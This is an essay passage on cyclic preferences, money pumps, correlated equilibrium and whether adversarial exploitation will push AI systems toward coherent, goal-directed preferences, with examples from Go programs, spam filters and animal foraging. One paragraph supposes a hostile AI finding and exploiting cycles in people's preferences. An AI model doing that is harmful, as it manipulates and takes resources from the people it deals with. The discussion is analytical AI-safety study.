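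Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. A program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore the positions it misjudges, so self-play may leave weaknesses even though fictitious play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games. All three defences were meant to improve the program's judgement of positions. None changed the program's goal, as a remedy for cyclic preferences would have to.

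Go programs may still have this weakness. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that the eight-time champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people could beat the best programs by deliberately playing foolishly. In ordinary play, even the best humans still get a head start. When Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in a game in July 2026, he began with two extra stones, an advantage that 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put at about 17 points.

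### Exploiting two players together

An outsider can sometimes make a guaranteed profit from two people together but not from either one alone. Rabinowicz's husband and wife lost money this way because they had different preferences, and two rock-paper-scissors players can lose money this way if they have different beliefs.

Ruth and Carl each expect to outguess the other. Ruth thinks that whatever she throws, she has a 40% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 30% of losing. Carl thinks the same about himself. An observer offers each a contract that pays the holder $1 for winning the round and costs them $1 for losing it. By their own estimates the contract is worth 40 − 30 = 10 cents, so both are happy to buy it for 8 cents.

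| Result | Observer pays Ruth | Observer pays Carl | Price of both contracts | Observer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth wins | $1 | −$1 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Draw | $0 | $0 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Carl wins | −$1 | $1 | $0.16 | $0.16 |

If only Ruth had bought a contract, the observer would have lost 92 cents whenever she won.

*Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) gives a test for one person, which comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. An opponent can combine the bets a person accepts into a certain loss for that person if and only if no single set of probabilities gives every one of those bets an expected payoff of at least zero. Ruth's bet passes this test with her probabilities, and Carl's passes with his. But no single set of probabilities can make both contracts worth 8 cents, because Ruth's gain is always Carl's loss.

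### Joint coherence and correlated equilibrium

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, extended de Finetti's test to games. They reasoned that choosing a move commits a player to accepting certain bets. If Ruth throws paper when she could have thrown rock, she must expect paper to do at least as well. She should therefore accept a small bet that pays the difference between paper's payoff and rock's. She wins 1 if Carl throws rock or paper, and loses 2 if he throws scissors. The bet is acceptable to her if she thinks the probability of scissors is at most 1/3, the same threshold as before for choosing paper over rock.

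An outside observer chooses the sizes of all such bets before the game, and the players' moves determine which bets take effect. An outcome (a combination of moves) is jointly incoherent if the observer can choose bets that never lose her money and that make her a profit if that outcome occurs. Otherwise, it is jointly coherent.

With these bets alone, the observer can be sure of not losing money, but she can't be sure of making any before the players move, because Nau and McCardle prove that every finite game has at least one jointly coherent outcome.

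Their main theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. One way to picture it is with a mediator who picks a combination of moves at random. The players know the probabilities, but the mediator tells each of them only their own move. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by disobeying while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' moves are independent of one another.

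*Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games* (Nau, 2011) gives an example that amounts to rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for drawing. A win pays 2, a loss pays 1 and a draw pays nothing. If both players choose each move with equal probability, they average 1 each. A mediator can raise that average to 1.5 by rolling a die to choose among the six combinations that aren't draws.

Suppose the mediator tells Ruth to throw paper. She knows Carl is equally likely to have been told to throw rock or scissors, so paper earns her an average of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Rock would earn (0 + 2)/2 = 1 and scissors (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so she obeys.

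The same mediator would fail in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Against an even chance of rock or scissors, paper earns 0 and rock earns 0.5, so Ruth would play rock when told to play paper.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has only one correlated equilibrium. Whatever the mediator tells Ruth, her best reply earns at least 0 on average, and more than 0 unless Carl's three moves look equally likely to her. She obeys only if obeying earns as much as her best reply, and the same goes for Carl. Since their payoffs add up to zero, both must average exactly 0. Each must therefore always find the other's moves equally likely, so all nine combinations of moves have probability 1/9.

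All nine outcomes are therefore jointly coherent, as the payoffs of the bets show. Ruth's bet on paper rather than rock pays 1, 1 and −2 over Carl's three possible throws, which adds up to zero. The payoffs of every other bet of this kind also add up to zero. Whatever bets the observer chooses, her results over the nine outcomes add up to zero, so she can't win in one outcome without losing in another.

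A player who always throws rock passes this test in every round, even while losing 1 each time to an opponent who throws paper. Joint coherence protects the players as a group from an outsider, but one player can still exploit another.

Ruth and Carl are vulnerable because they also bet on their beliefs. In another version of the theorem, players state a probability for each of the opponent's moves, given each possible move of their own, and accept bets at those odds. Their statements must then match a correlated equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, each player must therefore give each of the opponent's moves a probability of exactly 1/3. Ruth and Carl fail this stricter test whatever they throw.

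### When the moves alone reveal overconfidence

In some games, the observer can profit from overconfident players without asking what they believe. Nau and McCardle take this example from the economist Douglas Bernheim. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

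The best replies form a cycle here too. The row player should choose top if she expects right, and the column player should choose left if he expects top. She should choose bottom if she expects left, and he should choose right if he expects bottom. Each move makes sense given some belief about the other player, so a coherent player could choose either of the moves available to them.

Now suppose that whenever a player chooses an outer move, the observer makes the bets that compare it with each of that player's other two moves. If the players choose top and left, the row player's bets pay (0 − 5) + (0 − 7) = −12, and the column player's pay (7 − 5) + (7 − 0) = 9. The observer keeps the difference of 3. Her profits in the nine outcomes are:

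| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3 | 1 | 3 |

She never loses, and she profits unless the players choose middle and centre, which is the only jointly coherent outcome.

For play to end in a corner, the two players together must be overconfident. If the row player expects left or right, middle guarantees her 5, so top is worth choosing only if she is at least 5/7 sure of right. The column player needs the same confidence to choose an outer move over centre when he expects top or bottom. But only one of them gets 7 in any corner, so they can't both have a 5/7 chance of getting it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who thinks the opponent's moves are equally likely has no reason to avoid any throw, so her choice doesn't reveal overconfidence.

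Nau and McCardle hold that rational players should not let an observer use them "collectively as a money pump". They use the term broadly, since neither player needs to have cyclic preferences and the remedy is for the players to make their beliefs consistent with each other. Whether each player has a reason to do this is debatable. If Ruth wins the round, her contract leaves her 92 cents better off and Carl loses $1.08, so the pair's combined loss gives her no reason of her own to regret the purchase.

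## Whether adversaries push AI systems toward coherent preferences

Some writers on AI safety expect advanced AI systems to develop coherent preferences because agents with incoherent preferences lose resources. The mathematician Levine (2026) gives a recent version of this argument in *Math for AI safety*. An agent with cyclic preferences pays for each trade around the cycle and ends up poorer. Over time, competition may therefore favour agents that behave as if they were maximising some objective, even if nobody designed them to.

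When adversaries cause the losses, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will deal with adversaries.
2. Adversaries can profit from incoherent preferences.
3. Systems that lose in this way will correct themselves, or their developers will correct or replace them.
4. So the systems that remain will have coherent preferences.

The conclusion that adversaries will push AI systems toward coherent preferences is a prediction, so it requires losses that actually happen, or that someone expects and tries to prevent. Gustafsson's claim that cyclic preferences are irrational requires only that a money pump be possible.

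### How losses could change a system

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could lead to more coherent systems. A system might revise its own preferences, the process that produces systems might favour coherent ones, or coherent systems might outcompete the rest.

The first route has several conditions, according to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace. The system has to detect the incoherence and be able to change its preferences. The likely loss has to be large enough to deserve attention, and the system has to treat that loss as a reason to change. The last condition could fail because a system that approved of every trade might also accept the total loss.

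Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground could want to make exactly those twitches. Grace answered that coherence depends on the preferences a system actually has, not only on how an observer could describe its behaviour.

In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change, though an observer could suppose that it wanted this exact series of purchases.

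Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. She notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, but that engineers have sometimes achieved quickly what took evolution that long. AI Impacts acknowledges that the pressure may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

### Which axioms an adversary could enforce

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the most ambitious form of the argument, which concludes that advanced AI systems will behave as if maximising expected utility. This would require them to satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so the argument must show how an adversary could exploit violations of each one.

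The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whom Bales cites, objects that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk losing something it values and getting nothing in return. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes that agents satisfy its axioms, and it doesn't involve losses. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents who violate the axioms risk such losses, but they depend on further assumptions about how the agent will choose.

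Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent might be unable to rank a violin against a boat, even when the violin comes with $10. If it swapped the violin and $10 for the boat, and then the boat for the violin alone, it would lose $10. But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It could refuse to take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap, which wouldn't go against any preference because it doesn't prefer the violin to the boat.

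This agent has no utility function, yet nobody can force it into a loss. The rule wouldn't rescue Mr. S. in the same way, because he would have to refuse jobs that he prefers. Thornley's objection therefore does more damage to the claim that AI systems will maximise expected utility than to the narrower claim that they won't have cyclic preferences. (Bales suspects that an exploitation argument for completeness does work if the aim is only to model behaviour, but he doesn't develop one.)

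Bales finds a clearer gap in the case for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, and still pay a penny if the risk were one in a billion. This may be a poor trade, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a slightly smaller risk in return.

### The costs and benefits of becoming coherent

Bales also doubts that AI systems will avoid every form of exploitation that their preferences make possible. He accepts that developers, market selection and AI systems themselves will push AI to become more capable, and that this will probably make it less exploitable. But removing every exploitable preference has drawbacks, and the benefits may be small.

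Company boards are one of his examples. They face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Boards presumably survive because hardly anyone exploits these cycles, or because voting has other advantages. They are a useful comparison because they make trades and can lose money, unlike an electorate that only answers a poll.

His other example, democratic government, is less convincing. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and a third Z to X. The country could lose by acting on these preferences in turn, but each belongs to a different government, so they don't show that any single government had cyclic preferences.

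An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone exploits it. That person has to know about the preference, want to exploit it and be able to supply the right goods. Someone determined to take advantage of an AI system could also use methods that work on perfectly coherent agents, such as fraud, threats or a better understanding of the stock market.

In Bales's account, the drawbacks of becoming coherent include the effort and computation it requires. Developers could have spent the effort on something else, such as teaching the system about financial markets, and nobody can calculate the expected utility of every act across a very detailed set of possible situations.

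*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) makes a related point about the probabilities that language models give to statements. Checking a large set of them for full coherence is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but checking every small group of statements, up to some fixed size, is feasible. The paper concludes that any agent with limited resources can be coherent only up to some level. If an agent's probabilities were coherent on every group up to the fixed size, an adversary limited to bets on such groups would find nothing to exploit.

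The computational objection is weaker against transitivity alone. If a system scores each option independently of the alternatives and picks the one with the highest score, its preferences can't be cyclic, even if the scores are crude. The system may still violate other requirements of expected utility theory.

The third cost arises if an AI system with cyclic preferences designs its successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to drop or reverse at least one of them. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to exchange C for A, which its designer would see as paying to make things worse. So a system with cyclic preferences may have a reason not to build a coherent successor.

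Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI systems towards coherence, mainly in situations that they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is weaker than the claim he set out to test, that only coherent systems will remain, and much easier to defend.

The pressure toward coherence should depend on how much an adversary can take. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates this for a system whose current probabilities differ from the ones it should expect to have after learning more. Let D be the largest difference between the two probabilities for any event. If there is a limit on how much the system can owe, a bettor can guarantee taking at most D/(1 + D) of the system's starting wealth, or about 9% when D is 0.1. This result is about predictions, not preferences, but it shows that a small inconsistency need not lead to ruin.

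### How often anyone runs a money pump

The first premise also needs support, since most parties that deal with an AI system may not be hostile. *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2016 blog post, argues that the people an agent trades with are mostly neutral or cooperative, so deliberate money pumping is rare. It compares giving up cyclic preferences because someone might exploit them to never going outside because someone might attack you. It also makes Schick's point that the agent could stop trading.

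Participants in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a LessWrong discussion, had trouble finding a clear case. Someone suggested casinos, but others replied that many gamblers are paying for excitement. Another participant knew a man who, every few months, would buy a new games console, realise that he couldn't pay his rent, and sell it cheaply to friends. He seems to have been bad at planning. He preferred the console until the rent was due, and then he preferred the money.

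Several possible explanations for the lack of examples came up in the discussion. The profit from each trade may be too small to be worth the trouble, or victims may notice and change their behaviour after a few rounds. If victims do change, that supports the third premise of the argument, but only for preferences that someone has tried to exploit.

AI systems could be easier targets than people. Bales mentions that an adversary might obtain a system's source code. An adversary might also question a system thousands of times to find a cycle in its preferences, then exploit that cycle in every copy. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that a hostile AI could find cycles in people's preferences faster than people could correct them, but added that an AI with such resources would probably have better ways to achieve its goals.

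### When the competition itself is cyclic

So far the argument and its critics have dealt with the preferences of individual systems. A reader might object that competition often has no overall winner, as in rock-paper-scissors. If program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, selection cycles among them, so it might seem that the competitors will keep their cyclic preferences and the pressure towards coherence will fail.

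The objection assumes that the competitors started with cyclic preferences. But A could be a program that always throws rock, B one that always throws scissors and C one that always throws paper, and all three could prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing.

Selection can also remove cyclic preferences while the contest continues to cycle. Suppose each program has two versions that make identical throws. One has coherent preferences, and the other has cyclic preferences about something unrelated to the game, which a dealer exploits for an average of c per round. The coherent version earns c more than its twin against every opponent, so it strictly dominates the twin.

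If each version multiplies at a rate equal to its payoff, compared with the average, the number of exploitable programs for each coherent one shrinks in proportion to

e^(−ct)

after t rounds. With c at 0.05, it halves about every 14 rounds. The shares of rock, paper and scissors don't appear in this formula, so it makes no difference whether they are settled or going round.

The pressure toward coherence can fail for the reason Bales gives. If being coherent reduces a system's payoff by k per round, through computation or lost opportunities, the coherent version does better than its twin only if c is greater than k.

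A cyclic contest can delay selection for coherent preferences if no coherent program plays the same move as the exploitable one. If 60% of opponents throw scissors and the rest are evenly divided between rock and paper, an exploitable program that throws rock earns 0.40 from the game and loses 0.05 to exploitation, for a net payoff of 0.35. A coherent program that throws paper earns −0.40. For a while, selection favours the program with cyclic preferences because it plays the better move.

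The philosopher Donald Davidson, one of the three who told the story of Mr. S., later compared "preferred to" with "longer than". According to Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Anand answered with a comparison to sports teams, where a lower-ranked team may have the right players to beat the top team. Veit stresses that Anand offered this only as a metaphor, to show that the comparison with length proves little. The metaphor does show that, but a cycle of results among teams isn't evidence of what anybody prefers.

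*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* gives rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, a five-move version of the game, as an example of underlying values that form a non-transitive hierarchy. The game would show a cycle in values only if somebody valued each move above the ones it beats, regardless of what the opponent played.

### When adversaries defeat predictable play

Adversaries regularly beat AI systems by finding patterns in what they do, but these defeats don't necessarily show that the systems have incoherent preferences. Treating each one as evidence of incoherence could also lead us to overestimate how strongly adversaries already push AI systems towards coherent preferences.

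This reading confuses a predictable strategy with incoherent preferences. A player who always throws rock can lose every round without having cyclic preferences, and KataGo's defeats gave no evidence that it had any.

Selection against predictable play can favour the less coherent agent. A developer who kept whichever of Dan and Eva did better at rock-paper-scissors would keep Eva, even though her preferences among fruits are cyclic.

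So evidence that AI systems face adversaries supports the first premise but not the second. To support both, researchers would need cases where a system lost because it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and where making those preferences transitive stopped the losses.

### When a system keeps changing its strategy

The last mistake concerns systems that never settle on one strategy. Suppose an email provider's AI system can look for spam by checking links, attachments or wording, but has time for only one check per message. It starts with links. Spammers respond by sending attachments, so it switches to checking those. Spammers then put their whole pitch in the text, so it switches to wording. When they go back to using links, it goes back to checking links.

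The system chose each setting in response to different mail, so it may have wanted the same thing throughout, like a player in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Someone who saw only the settings might infer that it preferred attachments to links, wording to attachments, and links to wording.

Veit describes a man at a conference buffet who can choose steak, salad or sliced peaches. He takes the steak, and when there is food left over, he goes back for the salad and then the peaches. The options have the same names each time, but it isn't strange for him to choose the salad once he has had the steak.

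To test the spam filter properly, the provider could save one month's messages and offer the filter a choice between two checks at a time, using the same messages for every choice. If its choices still formed a cycle, changes in the spam could not explain it.

### Contests without a scale to climb

Cyclic competition affects what selection can achieve, even though it doesn't show that anyone has cyclic preferences. There may be no best strategy for selection to converge on, and a population may keep changing without getting better by any single measure.

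Some games do have such a measure. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley analysed them in 1996 using potential functions. A potential function assigns one number to each combination of strategies, and whenever one player alone changes strategy, that number changes by exactly as much as the player's payoff.

Suppose two drivers each choose between a bridge and a tunnel. The trip takes each driver 10 minutes if they choose different routes and 15 minutes if they choose the same one. A potential function for this game is 5 when the routes differ and 0 when they are the same. If both drivers are using the bridge and one switches to the tunnel, that driver saves 5 minutes and the potential rises by 5. Neither driver can then do better by switching.

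Suppose the players in any finite game with a potential function change strategy one at a time, and only when the change improves their own payoff. Every change raises the potential, and there are finitely many combinations of strategies, so the players must eventually stop. They stop at a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

Rock-paper-scissors has no potential function. Starting with rock against paper, the players can take turns switching to the winning move:

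| Player who switches | Player 1 then holds | Player 2 then holds | Gain to the player who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | rock | paper | |
| 1 | scissors | paper | 2 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | 2 |
| 1 | paper | rock | 2 |
| 2 | paper | scissors | 2 |
| 1 | rock | scissors | 2 |
| 2 | rock | paper | 2 |

A potential would have to rise by 12 over these six changes but end at its starting value, which is impossible. Monderer and Shapley also studied a looser kind of potential that only has to move in the same direction as the payoff. The game doesn't have this kind either, because each of the six changes raises the payoff of the player who makes it.

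A potential function resembles a utility function, but it rules out cycles of improvements made by several players, each judging by their own payoff, rather than cycles in one agent's preferences. Both players in the table have utility functions. Each gains 6 from their own changes and loses 6 from the other player's.

Developers could have the same problem if they kept each new version of an AI system only when it beat the previous one. The latest version could still lose to the first, even if every new version passed this test.

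Evolution sometimes follows this pattern in experiments with microbes. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* reports on yeast that carried a virus. Selection acted on both the viruses within each cell and the cells themselves, and the evolved populations were less fit than their ancestors, even though they had gained fitness over shorter periods.

*Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* tests a stricter requirement. If one strain grows 5% faster than a reference strain and another grows 2% faster, the first should have a 3% advantage over the second. In several combinations of strains, the measured advantage differed significantly from this prediction, typically by around 20 percentage points in either direction. Such a difference shows that fitness depends on which strains are present, but it needn't produce a cycle.

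Other populations do seem to improve along a single scale of fitness. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* cites hundreds of competitions among 21 samples from one population in a long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*. The competitions showed no significant departure from transitive fitness.

There is a mathematical reason to expect neat rankings among competitors that are very similar. Describe each competitor by a list of traits, x or y, and let f(x, y) be the margin by which x beats y. Exchanging the two reverses the sign. If f is smooth, then for competitors close to some common type,

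f(x, y) ≈ g · (x − y),

where g gives the advantage from a small increase in each trait. The right-hand side is the difference between two scores, g · x and g · y, so the contest is approximately transitive unless g is zero or nearly so. Competitors that have grown alike may therefore form a clear ranking even though a very different opponent could upset it. This fits the Go results, where the adversary that beat KataGo played quite unlike an ordinary strong program.

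### Animals whose best choices form a cycle

Selection need not eliminate every cycle in an animal's choices. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, found that the choices that maximise an animal's fitness can be intransitive.

In their model, as Veit describes it, an animal must survive the winter and can look for food in three ways. All three provide the same amount of food when they succeed, but differ in their chance of success and in the risk from predators. When the animal's energy reserves are neither very low nor full, its best choices between pairs of these options form a cycle. Houston and colleagues explain that an option can be valuable even when the animal doesn't choose it, because having it available insures against a run of bad luck.

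A simpler two-day example shows how insurance can create a cycle. The animal needs to find food once within two days. If it succeeds on the first day, it spends the second safely in its burrow.

| Feeding place | Finds food | Finds nothing | Killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The animal can reach only two of these places, the same two on both days. If it finds nothing on the first day, it should go to whichever place is more likely to have food on the second.

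| Places available | Chance of survival if it starts at the first | Chance of survival if it starts at the second | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52 | 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.56 | B |
| B and C | 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.68 | 0.70 | C |
| A and C | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.76 | 0.70 | A |

So the animal should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Place A is a good start when C is the fallback, because the animal can try the safe place first and still have a 70% chance the next day. When B is the only fallback, starting at A is too slow.

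This cycle is in one animal's choices rather than among competing strategies, so in that respect it is closer to Mr. S. than to rock-paper-scissors. But the pair on offer changes the animal's future as well as its present options, much as the broker's choice of portfolio also determined which portfolio she had to beat. When the animal's plans are described in full, they have a single order by chance of survival: A then C (0.76), C (0.70), B then C (0.68), B then B (0.56), and A then B (0.52).

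The cycle disappears if C is always available on the second day, whichever pair the animal can reach on the first. Starting at A then gives a 76% chance of survival, C gives 70% and B gives 68%, so the animal should choose A over both of the others and C over B. It has no cyclic preference that a trader could exploit. It would give something up to have A and C available instead of A and B, but it would give up nothing to switch back.

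Time can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a later model by McNamara, Houston and Pete Trimmer in which foods take different amounts of time to eat. It compares the animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. If houses A and B are the only options, B may be the better purchase, but the possibility of buying house C can make A the best choice, because the houses take different amounts of time to finish.

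Some cycles in animals' choices have no such explanation. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, researchers gave roundworms a choice between two smells at a time. At certain doses, the worms preferred the first smell to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The researchers ruled out that the cycle came from pooling worms with different transitive rankings, and traced it to how single sensory neurons respond.

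By contrast, *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* found that the flies' choices were transitive and that their preferred matings produced more offspring. Selection may have had more effect on mate choice, which directly determines how many offspring an animal has, than on choices among smells whose doses the researchers had adjusted to produce a cycle.
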